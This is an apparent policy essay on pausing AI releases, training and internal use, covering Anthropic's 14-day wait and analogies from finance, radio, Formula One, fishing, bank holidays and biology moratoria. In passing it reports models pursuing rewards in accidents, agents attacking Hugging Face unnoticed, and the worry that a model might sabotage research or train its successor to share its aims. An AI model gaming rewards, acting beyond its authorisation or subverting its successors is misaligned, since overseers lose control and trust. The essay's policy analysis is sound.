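One large jump in AI capability is worse than several small ones when the people who must adapt can only work at a limited speed. Suppose maintainers can repair 1,000 software flaws a month, and each month's progress lets models find another 1,000. With monthly releases, the maintainers keep up. After a two-month blackout, attackers can find 2,000 flaws at once, and half of them are still unrepaired a month later. But if the maintainers had access to the unreleased models during the blackout, they could have repaired most of the flaws before attackers could look for them.

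A large jump in capability is also worse when people learn from each step. A small accident with a weaker model may warn everyone about a stronger one, but a blackout can keep the weaker model from ever reaching the public. On the other hand, criminals cannot misuse a model that nobody has released, and testers may do better with two months for one model than with one month for each of two. Unless defenders and testers have access during a release blackout, though, it mostly delays the problem and makes it more sudden.

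### Stopping training

A training blackout slows the growth of capability itself if it covers enough of the training. Stopping only pretraining would not have prevented most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. OpenAI recently published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that this loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement came from later stages, especially teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

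Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. A blackout that covered only pretraining might then make accidents like this year's more likely, since several of them involved models that pursued rewards.

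Pretraining has become more important again since GPT-5.3, so stopping it would probably slow developers more now than in 2024. But Lifland estimates that six weeks without pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which suggests that the other stages can make up for much of the loss.

The AI Futures Project proposes stopping all training at once by having developers use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. Nobody would have to decide which jobs count as training, and the companies would keep earning money. A developer could get around the rule by producing a large stock of training data beforehand or having another company produce it during the stop, so the group would also forbid developers to buy AI-generated data or train on records of their customers' use. Engineers could still make existing models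 cheaper to run, which would help them later.

A total stop would halt safety research that needs computing power, unless the rule exempted it. It would also slow developers' progress the most. The AI Futures Project treats it as a stopgap until governments can enforce something more precise. A total stop suits an investigation into a fault that may lie in the whole industry's training methods, because releasing fewer models would not stop such a fault from causing another accident during training.

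The overhang after a training blackout should be smaller than after a release blackout, because developers would have no better model ready to release. Some overhang would remain, since researchers would still have ideas and write code, and new chips would still arrive. If this preparation let developers recover half of the lost progress soon after a two-month stop, capability would jump by a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.4. A stop of several years could leave a much larger stock of unused chips, and the AI Futures Project warns that AI might then advance very fast if the agreement collapsed.

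### Stopping internal use

A newly trained model may be more useful to the company's researchers than to its customers. Anthropic estimates that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and takes some part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). A ban on all AI assistance would disrupt nearly all of this work. A waiting period is much milder, because it keeps only the newest model out of research for a fixed time, and researchers can continue using its predecessor.

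A blackout on internal use is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. It also gives a company time to test a model before giving it access to sensitive systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that AI agents doing research inside a laboratory can reach its most sensitive code, data and models, much as an employee can. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence how later models develop. The AI Futures Project worries that a model might do this on its own, by sabotaging research or training the next model to share its aims. A blackout that covers only releases does not protect against either danger, because the company can still use the model internally.

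If companies are allowed to sell a model before using it in their own research, the public could receive it first. The AI Futures Project likes this because it would give society more time to respond to each model. But Anthropic's wait binds only Anthropic, so if it released a model on the first day of its wait, OpenAI could use that model for AI research two weeks before Anthropic did. A joint agreement would have to keep participants from using one another's new models as well as their own.

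In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, objects to the general direction of such rules. He agrees that humans must keep control over how AI develops. But companies have long used AI to improve AI, and he fears that policies against the practice will ignore the costs to economic growth and national security. Amodei also accepts that the practice is old and often harmless. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei says that AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to make their chips more efficient. He describes a spectrum from such routine work to full recursive self-improvement and offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line between the two.

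Ball's objection would be strong against a ban on AI assistance, but it is weaker against a wait of only a few weeks, because older models stay in use.

### Anthropic's 14-day rule

Anthropic's 14 days begin once it has trained a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Work on alignment, security and other kinds of safety is exempt. The 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests for the law would apply to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend that period substantially.

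Both phrases are ambiguous. The frontier could be the company's own or the whole industry's. If it is the industry's, a company in second place could use each new model immediately, as long as it was weaker than the leader's. This might be acceptable in a rule meant to restrain the leader, but it would let the others catch up.

Developers could also avoid the wait through a series of small updates. Ten successive 7% improvements would nearly double a model's capability, though each might be too small to count as significant. A rule could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that went through the full waiting period. The rule would also need to define when training ends, because developers often continue reinforcement learning on a model that already works, and a company could delay the official end while its researchers used an unfinished version.

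The exemption for safety work is sensible, since testing a new model is one of the main reasons for waiting. It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. Better monitoring tools, for example, might also help a company train more capable agents. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work is exempt, and that Amodei's essay mentions no published log of what the new model does during the wait. The essay does say an outside evaluator could judge what counts as safety work.

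In one week in July, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development. If that share rose sharply during every wait, outsiders could reasonably ask whether the company was relabelling other work. But a single week is a poor baseline, and even an honest company would probably do more safety testing just after finishing a model.

The AI Futures Project would avoid the distinction by making companies publish the code and results of exempt work, with limited exceptions. A developer that used the exemption to make its models more capable would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. The group admits that too much openness could make the research less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of it.

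The exemption is also weak because a model doing security research may need the same access to internal systems as one doing other research. The 14-day period therefore slows self-improvement more reliably than it protects the company from a model it has not finished testing.

### How much a wait delays the next model

Suppose that a company's next model needs 90 days of research at the rate the company achieves with its previous model, and that its new model doubles this rate. With no wait before using the new model, the research takes 45 days. With a 14-day wait, the company completes 14 days' worth of research during the wait, and the remaining 76 days' worth takes 38 days at the doubled rate, so the next model is ready after 52 days. A 60-day wait raises the total to 75 days, and a 90-day wait raises it to 90.

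More generally, if the wait is *w* days and the new model multiplies the rate by *s*, the research takes *w* + (90 − *w*)/*s* days, for *w* up to 90. Doubling is only one possibility. METR's range for the recent speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions research, based on interviews with AI researchers, estimating that progress could become 2 to 20 times faster. The table gives the time until the next model is ready, rounded to whole days.

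| Wait | New model speeds research 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 45 | 30 | 5 |
| 14 days | 72 | 52 | 39 | 18 |
| 60 days | 83 | 75 | 70 | 62 |
| 90 days | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the new model doubles the speed of research, each day of waiting delays its successor by half a day, so Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by only seven days. The delay is about three days if the new model makes research just 1.3 times as fast, and 13 days if it makes research 20 times as fast. In the last case, the research takes almost four times as long as it would with no wait. A waiting period therefore delays the next model most when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when supporters most want a delay. The AI Futures Project adds that people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly have less reason to oppose such a rule, because they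 should expect it to change little.

The example assumes that the old model keeps working throughout the wait, that staff and computing power stay the same, and that the new model is fully useful on the day the wait ends. It also assumes that the exempt safety work does not speed up other research. In practice, researchers could spend the wait preparing experiments for the new model to run, which would shorten the delay. Some work, such as a long training run, may take a fixed time however good the model is, and this would reduce both the speed-up and the effect of the wait.

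Doubling is probably too high an estimate for a single new model today. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, and several models contributed to the change. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily work out a figure for one model.

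In this example, a 90-day wait means the new model contributes nothing to its immediate successor, so a longer wait would affect only later models. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months as its best guess. It expects that, at high levels of capability, such a rule would slow progress more than a limit on computing power for research would.

Critics such as Häggström think 14 days is far too short. The example partly supports them, because a week's delay per model leaves little time to learn anything new about its dangers. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a "first small step". According to The Straits Times, he says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

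Competition is another reason for starting with a short wait. If Anthropic alone waited 60 days and each new model doubled its rate of research, it would lose 30 days per model. After three models it would be 90 days behind where it would otherwise have been, and American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. This is a good reason to ask rivals to accept the same wait, but it gives little reason to think that 14 days is enough.

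### Separate clocks or one common window

An agreement could have every participant keep its new models out of research between the same two dates, instead of starting each company's wait when its own model is ready. The two arrangements can slow a given company equally but affect competition between companies very differently.

Suppose company A finishes a model today and company B will finish an equally good one in 60 days. As before, each then needs 90 days of research for its next model, and a new model doubles the rate of research. A common window opens today, lasts 60 days and covers any model finished from today on. The table counts days from today.

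| Arrangement | A's next model | B's next model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Day 45 | Day 105 | 60 days |
| Separate 60-day waits | Day 75 | Day 135 | 60 days |
| Common 60-day window | Day 75 | Day 105 | 30 days |

Under the common window, A loses 30 days and B loses nothing. A has a new model that would double its rate of research, but must leave it unused for all 60 days. B would have worked at the old rate anyway, because its new model is not ready until the window closes. If B finished its model halfway through the window instead, it would lose 15 days. In general, a company loses half the time left in the window when it finishes its model, so a company that finishes just as the window opens loses the most.

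If the same window opened 60 days from now, B would be the company that had just finished a model. Its next model would slip from day 105 to day 135, while A would already have completed its next model on day 45. A's lead in that generation would grow from 60 days to 90. When the window opens can therefore matter as much to a company as how long it lasts, and each company would want it to open just after a rival had finished a model.

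Separate waits avoid this dispute because they delay each company by the same amount and leave the order unchanged, as long as the companies' models speed up research equally. That may make them easier for the leading company to accept. But they need a reliable record of when each company finished training, which companies normally keep secret. A joint investigation after an accident would still need a common window, even though some companies would lose more than others.

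Companies could also adjust their schedules to a window announced in advance. Under the rule in the example, a developer that finished a model the day before the window opened could use it freely throughout. Developers close to finishing would have a reason to hurry, and might cut short the testing the blackout was supposed to allow. Extending the rule to models finished in the few weeks before the window would reduce this incentive, though companies would then hurry to finish before the earlier date.

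## Blackout periods in finance, radio, sport and fishing

Central bankers, racing teams and fishing crews have all worked under compulsory blackout periods, and many shifted work to the days before and after. AI developers who knew the dates of a blackout in advance might do the same. These cases also show how precisely an authority has to define an activity to stop it, and how long a breach can go unnoticed.

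### The Federal Reserve before a rate decision

Federal Reserve officials who set US interest rates can move markets with a careless remark, so they and their staff stop talking publicly about monetary policy around each of their meetings. Under the Fed's written policy, the blackout begins at midnight on the second Saturday before a regular meeting and ends at 11:59 p.m. on the day after it. The current blackout runs from November 28 to December 10, 2026. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists eight for 2026, each 13 days long, which together cover more than a quarter of the year.

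The stated purpose of the Federal Reserve's blackout policy is to help its committee deliberate and to keep the committee's communications clear. Officials keep working and debating in private during the blackout, so it is more like a blackout on releasing AI models than one on training them. An earlier rule for Fed staff set a limit that outsiders could check. It barred staff from telling the public anything about the economy or monetary policy unless the Fed had cleared the information and made it widely available before the blackout began.

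According to the Federal Reserve's calendar, a second blackout, on officials' financial trading, covers the same dates. Its purpose is much like that of blackouts for company insiders, who might otherwise profit from results that other shareholders have not seen. But trades are far easier to hide than speeches. Fortune (2025) reported that Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor until August 2025, had disclosed more than a dozen trades in individual stocks, several of them made during blackouts. According to National Mortgage News, these included a purchase of shares in the restaurant chain Cava on March 13, 2024, six days before a meeting, and a sale of Southwest shares on April 29, the day before another. Kugler said that her spouse had carried out certain trades without her knowledge and had not intended to break any rules.

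The US Office of Government Ethics released the full list in November 2025, about a year and a half after the April trade. Kugler had acknowledged some of her spouse's purchases in 2024, according to another report by Fortune (2025), and the Fed's ethics staff later referred the matter to its inspector general, who opened an investigation. The system worked, but slowly, and it relied on officials reporting their own trades. In an AI blackout, everyone would notice a release, as they would a speech, but internal use would be like a trade, which outsiders learn about only when it is reported. If rivals had to wait for a yearly declaration to learn about internal use, a blackout of a few weeks would be long over.

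Fed officials also talk more just before a blackout begins. investingLive's *Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) blackout period began on the weekend* (2024) notes that they often schedule important speeches for the last days before it, to prepare markets for the rate decision. In the two weeks before this October's blackout, at least five of them said in some form that there was no urgency about rates, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says no more market hints as October blackout begins* (2026). Kevin Warsh, the chairman, said that the Fed was not in the business of giving such hints. This rush is mostly harmless, because investors hear the officials' views a little earlier. A rush to release AI models before a blackout would be worse if companies cut their testing short to meet the date.

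Even a rule this exact can become hard to apply when the event it depends on changes. On November 12 the Fed announced that its October 2027 meeting would cover broad strategy and not include a vote on interest rates. At about the same time, its blackout calendar disappeared from its website. *The Curious Case of the Vanished FOMC Blackout Schedule* (Cloud Y, 2026) asks whether a meeting without a vote needs a blackout. The policy's wording covers every regularly scheduled meeting, so it probably still applies, although the main reason for it is gone. An AI agreement whose blackouts began whenever a company "finished a training run" could have the same problem if companies started updating their models continuously.

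### Silence on the distress frequencies

For much of the twentieth century, ships called for help on two radio frequencies, 500 kHz for Morse code and 2182 kHz for voice. Ships and coast stations also used these frequencies for ordinary calls to one another, which could drown out the weak signal of a ship with a broken mast and failing batteries. So they all stopped transmitting and listened for three minutes, twice an hour.

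The FCC's *Watch requirement during silence periods*, a US rule from the 1990s, set the listening times at 15 and 45 minutes past the hour for Morse and at the hour and half-hour for voice. On 500 kHz, a licensed radio officer had to listen through headphones or a loudspeaker. Clocks in ships' radio rooms had these minutes shaded in red and green as a reminder. According to a search-and-rescue manual published by PUC Overheid, a Dutch government site, the international requirement for ships to carry 500 kHz equipment ended in February 1999. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Watch requirement during silence periods* still forbids ships to transmit on 2182 kHz during the voice periods, except for distress, urgency or safety messages. A matching rule in the Code applies to coast stations.

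The radio silence rule was easy to follow because each frequency was silent for only a tenth of the time, and ships could send ordinary messages on other frequencies during the silence. It also needed few inspectors, because everyone in range was already listening and could hear any station that broke it.

The silence was useful because it made faint signals audible, and a short AI blackout might similarly help expose unauthorised agents. OpenAI took about a week to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Unauthorised work is hard to pick out when so many agents are running. If a developer stopped all its agents for a few hours, anything still running would be much easier to find. If several developers did so together, companies such as Hugging Face could also look for unexplained agents on their own networks. The analogy is imperfect because people outside the agreement could keep running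 their own agents.

The exemption for emergencies is also easier to police in radio than it would be in AI. A distress call is public, so others can answer it and may discover that it was false. An AI company would do its exempt safety work in private, where rivals could not check it.

### Formula One's shutdowns and testing limits

Formula One is the closest of these cases to AI, because its teams are technical rivals that stop their engineering work under the same rules and submit to audits. FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), the governing body's current operational rulebook, requires each team to shut down for 14 consecutive days in July or August and for nine days from December 24. The summer shutdown falls to 13 days if the gap between races is too short. Engine manufacturers must shut down for the same lengths of time. Each team chooses its own summer dates and reports them to the FIA early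 in the season, but the calendar has only one long summer break, so the teams stop at about the same time.

During a shutdown, a team may not use a wind tunnel, simulate airflow on a computer, make parts or assemble cars. Nobody engaged in design, development or production may work, except to prepare at the track for the next race. The team may not pass the work to suppliers, and it must tell them the shutdown dates. It may maintain its buildings and computer networks, service cars for exhibitions and, with the FIA's agreement, repair a car badly damaged in the previous race. It may upgrade its simulation software but not develop new simulation methods. An AI agreement would need a similar line between keeping a system running and improving it.

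The rule stops the engineers as well as their machines, which reduces the overhang. An AI company would also have to stop its models from doing research, because they could otherwise continue while the staff were away.

The rulebook also covers companies that work in several countries. If local law or a trade union makes an engine manufacturer's factory close in a different week, that factory may move part of its shutdown. But the manufacturer must declare that the staff concerned will not go to work in a country where its factories are still open. AI developers also have offices and data centres in several countries, and could move computing work between them much more easily than a manufacturer can move mechanics.

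RacingNews365 (2026) says Formula One's summer shutdown is meant to control costs and give staff a rest, since teams would otherwise feel they had to keep developing their cars all summer. Each team therefore benefits from its own stop as well as from everyone else's. A blackout would also give AI staff a rest, but it would save their employers much less money, because a developer pays most of the cost of its chips whether it uses them or not.

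For the rest of the year, the FIA limits how much aerodynamic research each team may do. It divides the year into six testing periods of eight to ten weeks and gives weaker teams larger allowances. The table shows the limits for one period at four championship positions.

| Championship position | Share of base limit | Wind-tunnel runs | Hours with the wind on | New designs simulated | Computing units (millions) |
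|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70% | 224 | 56 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
| 4th | 85% | 272 | 68 | 1,700 | 5.1 |
| 7th | 100% | 320 | 80 | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 10th or lower, or a new team | 115% | 368 | 92 | 2,300 | 6.9 |

To count computing units, a team multiplies the number of processor cores by the running time in hours and by the clock speed in gigahertz. A simulation on 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz for ten hours uses 30,000 units. The team in seventh place could run 200 such simulations in a period, and the champion 140. Only the main calculation counts towards this limit, not preparing the simulation or analysing its results.

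A limit like this becomes looser as software improves, because teams learn more from the same number of units. The FIA promises to revise its limits periodically for this reason. It also counts new designs, and it bars teams from running the main calculation on graphics processors, the kind of chip widely used in AI, until at least 2028. A cap on AI computing would need frequent revision too, and the people revising it would have to know about improvements that each company would rather keep secret.

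The FIA has several ways to check what teams report. Each team declares its wind tunnel and computers in advance, including the model and number of processors, and submits its figures within 14 days of the end of a testing period. It takes a time-stamped colour image at the start of every wind-tunnel run and keeps the geometry of every simulation for two years, unless the FIA agrees to earlier deletion. Engine manufacturers photograph each test bench every ten minutes and record its activity with FIA-approved equipment. Independent inspections take place from time to time.

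A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess in a later period. In the rulebook's example, a team that makes 325 wind-tunnel runs when the limit is 320 may make only 270 in the next period. The penalty is well designed because it takes away the same thing the team gained by cheating. An AI agreement could copy it by adding ten days to a company's next waiting period for each day of forbidden use. But the penalty only deters a team that expects to be caught and to need its allowance later. A company that thought one secret week would put it permanently ahead might accept the risk.

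The FIA can also rely on teams to stay because they cannot win the Formula One championship anywhere else, whereas an AI company that left a voluntary agreement could still train and sell models. The sport has few outsiders to worry about, so it can be generous to newcomers. Its shutdown rule does not bind a new engine manufacturer until a year after the FIA has confirmed its entry. A similar grace period in AI would address the complaint that such rules protect incumbents, but it might let a well-funded newcomer catch up while everyone else waited.

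Formula One has also restricted early work on a future product. Before the large rule changes of 2026, teams could not use wind tunnels or airflow simulations to develop the new cars until January 1, 2025 (Cooper, 2023, *FIA formalises ban on 2026 F1 aero testing*). The Race's *How F1's aero development ban for 2026 cars will work* explains that the ban kept teams from sacrificing their 2024 season to get a head start, as Haas and Sauber had more or less done before an earlier rule change. Teams still had to decide when in 2025 to stop developing their current car and work only on the next one.

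### The halibut derby

A 1923 convention between the United States and Canada, reprinted by the International Pacific Halibut Commission, closed the North Pacific halibut fishery to both countries' boats from November 16 to February 15, on the high seas as well as in their own waters. Regulators later also limited the catch by shortening the season when too many boats joined the fishery.

Rainshadow Northwest (2023) reports that the fishing season shrank from six months to four, then to two, and by the 1990s consisted of two 24-hour openings a year. About 20,000 people on some 5,000 boats raced for the best places. So much fish arrived at once that processors left some of it lying for days or weeks. Crews went out even if there was a storm on opening day, because they could not afford to miss it, and some of them died. Clem Tillion, a former member of the regional fishery council, called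 the system "murder by government" in an interview with NPR (2019).

The total catch depends on the number of boats, the days they fish and how much each boat lands in a day. Regulators controlled only the days, so owners bought more and faster boats, overloaded them, put off maintenance and let crews go without sleep. In the last years before the system changed, the fleet still landed its entire limit of about 43 million pounds in a few days, and often exceeded it. The sablefish season off West Yakutat in Alaska also shrank, from 200 days in 1984 to 10 in 1994.

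In 1995 the US government gave each eligible owner in the Alaskan fishery a share of the year's catch, called an individual quota. The first season ran from March 15 to November 15, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Season Dates for Fishing under the Individual Fishing Quota (IFQ) Program* (2024). Owners could now wait for good weather because nobody else could take their share. The government also repealed three rules that had been necessary only because of the old race for fish (Federal Register, 1995). The race continued much longer off Washington, Oregon and California, where boats fished for years in ten-hour openings, according to SeafoodNews' *Area 2A Halibut Opener Will Likely Return to One Day This Year*.

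An AI blackout limits time in the same way. If developers had to stop training for two months a year, a company could make up the loss by training 20% more in each of the other ten. It could not do this immediately if its chips were already busy, but it could buy more chips if it knew that the blackouts would recur. Its staff might also work longer hours and test less, and tired people make the kind of careless mistakes that contributed to this year's incidents. Frequent, predictable blackouts are therefore more likely than a single blackout after an accident to cause a race.

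Fishing quotas suggest that regulators should limit total activity and let each company choose its own pace. In AI, that might mean a yearly allowance of computing power for research. Such an allowance would probably do less to calm the race than quotas did for halibut. A quota guaranteed each owner a certain weight of fish whatever the others did, but an allowance of computing power would not guarantee an AI company any customers, so each company would still want to finish first.

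### The bank closures of 1933

In the winter of 1932–33, many Americans feared that their banks would fail and withdrew their money. State governments began closing banks temporarily and called the closures "holidays". Nevada was first, on October 31, 1932 (Engemann, *Banking Panics of 1931-33*). On February 14, 1933, the governor of Michigan closed the state's banks to save one large bank in Detroit.

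Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, argues that Michigan's bank closure started the panic the governor had hoped to prevent. People in other states took it as proof that banks were unsafe and rushed to withdraw their cash before their own governors closed the banks too. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (1933) reported in March that many people in neighbouring states had begun to doubt their banks after Maryland closed its own on February 25. Cash held by people nationwide rose from $5.47 billion on February 8 to $7.25 billion on March 8, and almost all of the increase came after the Michigan closure. The Cato Institute cites the historian Robert Lynn Fuller for a similar account, in which depositors became hysterical only once states had begun to close banks or limit withdrawals.

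New York came under the most pressure, but its bankers did not want to close. Jabaily recounts in *Bank Holiday of 1933* that several of the most prominent thought a closure would hurt their prestige and told the governor they would "rather stay open and take their beating". On March 3 they agreed to a closure, on condition that the record showed they had not asked for it. AI companies may be just as reluctant to propose a joint stop, since the first to do so could look as if its own models were in trouble, so a stop ordered by someone else would be easier for them to accept.

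By the morning of March 4, every state had closed its banks or restricted them. The measures ranged from complete closure in 28 states to limits on withdrawals in others, and at least two banks in New York City stayed open despite the governor's order. President Franklin Roosevelt, who took office that day, replaced the state measures with a national rule. From 1 a.m. on March 6, no bank in the United States could do business without the Treasury's permission. The proclamation, printed in the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* (1933), defined a bank broadly enough to include credit unions and private lenders, and cited penalties of up to ten years in prison.

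Dighe explains in *Saving Private Capitalism* why a national closure could work where state closures had not. A state closure made people elsewhere fear that their own banks would close next, but once every bank had shut, there were no open banks left to run on. The closure also gave officials a few days to write an emergency law and decide which banks were sound. Banks began to reopen in stages on March 13, and within days about 70% of them, holding some 90% of all deposits, were open. People queued to redeposit their cash, and by the end of March they had returned about two-thirds of what they had withdrawn since early February. However, some 4,000 banks never reopened.

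Historians disagree about what restored confidence. Silber credits the government's promise to supply reopened banks with as much cash as they needed, which amounted to full deposit insurance. He thinks only the financially naive could have believed that officials had examined thousands of banks in a week. Dighe replies that the public may well have been naive, and that even the *Wall Street Journal* did not question the review. Wigmore (1987) mostly credits controls on gold and foreign exchange and the devaluation of the dollar. On all three accounts, the closure gave the government time to act, and other government measures ended the crisis.

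A quick review would be less useful in AI than it was for banks in 1933, when the belief that banks were safe helped to make them safe because people stopped withdrawing their money. Trust does not make an AI model safer, so if officials approved each developer's restart after a hurried inspection, they might calm the public without reducing the danger.

Each time a state closed its banks, it became harder for the remaining banks to stay open, so closures spread across the country almost by themselves. AI developers face the opposite pressure, because when one stops, its rivals gain customers and have more reason to continue. A stop by one company is therefore unlikely to spread to the others unless public opinion or a government pushes them.

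### Noticing a breach, covering the field and containing the rush

The time it takes to discover a breach matters most when the stop is short. Other stations could hear a ship that broke radio silence within seconds, and anyone could see that a bank had opened. Discovery can take much longer in Formula One. A team reports its testing up to two weeks after the end of a period that lasts at least eight, so a breach on the first day might not appear in its figures for ten weeks or more. The FIA can tolerate this delay because the same teams will be racing again next season and it can punish them then. But if AI developers stopped for five weeks after an accident and reported on the same schedule, the blackout would end before anyone had read the first report. They would need continuous records that outsiders could inspect during the stop.

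In all five cases, one authority could give orders to everyone who mattered, or several governments had agreed on the same rule. The bank closures show why that authority has to reach far enough, since a governor could close banks only in one state while depositors' fear spread to others. The US government could stop every American AI developer at once, so that none would lose ground to another, but it could not stop Chinese developers. The halibut convention is a more hopeful precedent, because two countries closed a shared fishery to both their fleets. But halibut boats were much easier to see than training runs, and Canada and the United States were on far better terms than China and the United States are now.

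The rush before and after a stop is easier to prevent than the halibut derby might suggest. Formula One's summer shutdown falls in a ten-week testing period, which is two weeks longer than the periods just before and after it but has the same allowance of wind-tunnel runs and computing units as any other. A team can use its full allowance in the eight weeks when its factory is open, and it gains nothing by working faster than that requires. The halibut fleet shared a single total limit, so each crew hurried to take fish before the others did. An AI blackout would be less likely to start a race if each developer also had its own computing limit for the months around it.

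## Moratoria in science and arms control

Rivals have sometimes stopped work when no single authority could order them to, because they feared an accident or because the race was costing too much. Geneticists did so in 1974 and flu researchers in 2012. The nuclear powers stopped testing bombs in 1958, and the great naval powers stopped building battleships in 1922, ten years after Winston Churchill first proposed a similar stop without success. These four cases cannot be used to estimate how often moratoria succeed, because they are famous and well documented, whereas a call to stop that everyone ignored would have left little trace.

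### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copied it as it multiplied. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so an escaped laboratory strain might spread its new genes widely.

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter asking colleagues worldwide to join them in postponing two narrowly defined types of experiment. One type would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.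 For experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, the signatories asked only that colleagues think carefully beforehand.

They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Several of them had built such molecules themselves, so they were also giving up work of their own. They set no end date, but during the pause they wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they wanted an international meeting early the next year.

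Many scientists protested, but the recombinant DNA moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, biologists had little to gain from secret experiments, since scientists earn credit by publishing. An AI developer, however, can gain a great deal from a model it keeps secret.

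About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. It described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out and used only bacteria that rigorous tests had shown could not spread outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Precautions were to be strictest at first and change as people learned more.

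The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, therefore dates the moratorium from 1974 to 1976, although the scientists at Asilomar had agreed after seven months that most work could resume.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging of the four cases, partly because it was the easiest. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the techniques had no practical application yet, so nobody was losing sales. At Asilomar, the scientists also realised that they could make the work safer by breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they agreed to share them freely. AI developers have no equivalent, since nobody knows how to build a highly capable model that would be harmless if it escaped.

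### Bird flu, 2012

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. By late 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. In December, the US government asked the journals *Nature* and *Science* to leave out details that would let others repeat the work (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012).

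On January 20, 2012, the two teams and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The Independent counted 39 signatories. According to Nature's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), they stopped any research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with live viruses that could already spread between ferrets. In their letter, as quoted in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, they promised to explain the benefits of the work at an international forum and to give governments time to decide what to do. The signatories already thought their laboratories were safe and wanted time to persuade others, whereas Berg's group had wanted to find out whether its experiments were dangerous.

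The researchers extended the 60-day pause to about a year so that officials could review safety and security. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had met the conditions for restarting after almost eight months and that others were close. A Dutch commission had approved the enhanced level-3 laboratory in which Fouchier's team worked. Canada's public health agency, however, had decided in January 2012 that viruses able to spread efficiently between people needed level 4, the highest.

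The flu researchers ended the pause themselves in early 2013, so the people who wanted to resume the work also judged that enough had been done. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote that some countries had met the aims and others were close, in almost the same words as in October. Either little had changed in those three months or the remaining countries were slow to decide.

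The year-long pause in mutant-flu research was probably not used well. Governments reviewed their rules, but the Dutch and the Canadians still disagreed about what kind of laboratory was safe enough. Both disputed papers came out during the pause, and the second showed that as few as five mutations could let the virus spread through the air between ferrets. Butler (2012), in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*, reported fears that more laboratories would take up the work once the pause ended, multiplying the risk of an accidental release. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind and did not lift that ban until December 2017, which suggests that the first pause had not settled the matter.

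Berg's group said at the outset what had to happen before work resumed. The flu researchers chose a length first and only later worked out the conditions for restarting, which may be why their pause lasted six times as long as planned. AI developers could easily repeat this mistake, because a fixed number of days is simpler to announce than a list of things to finish.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

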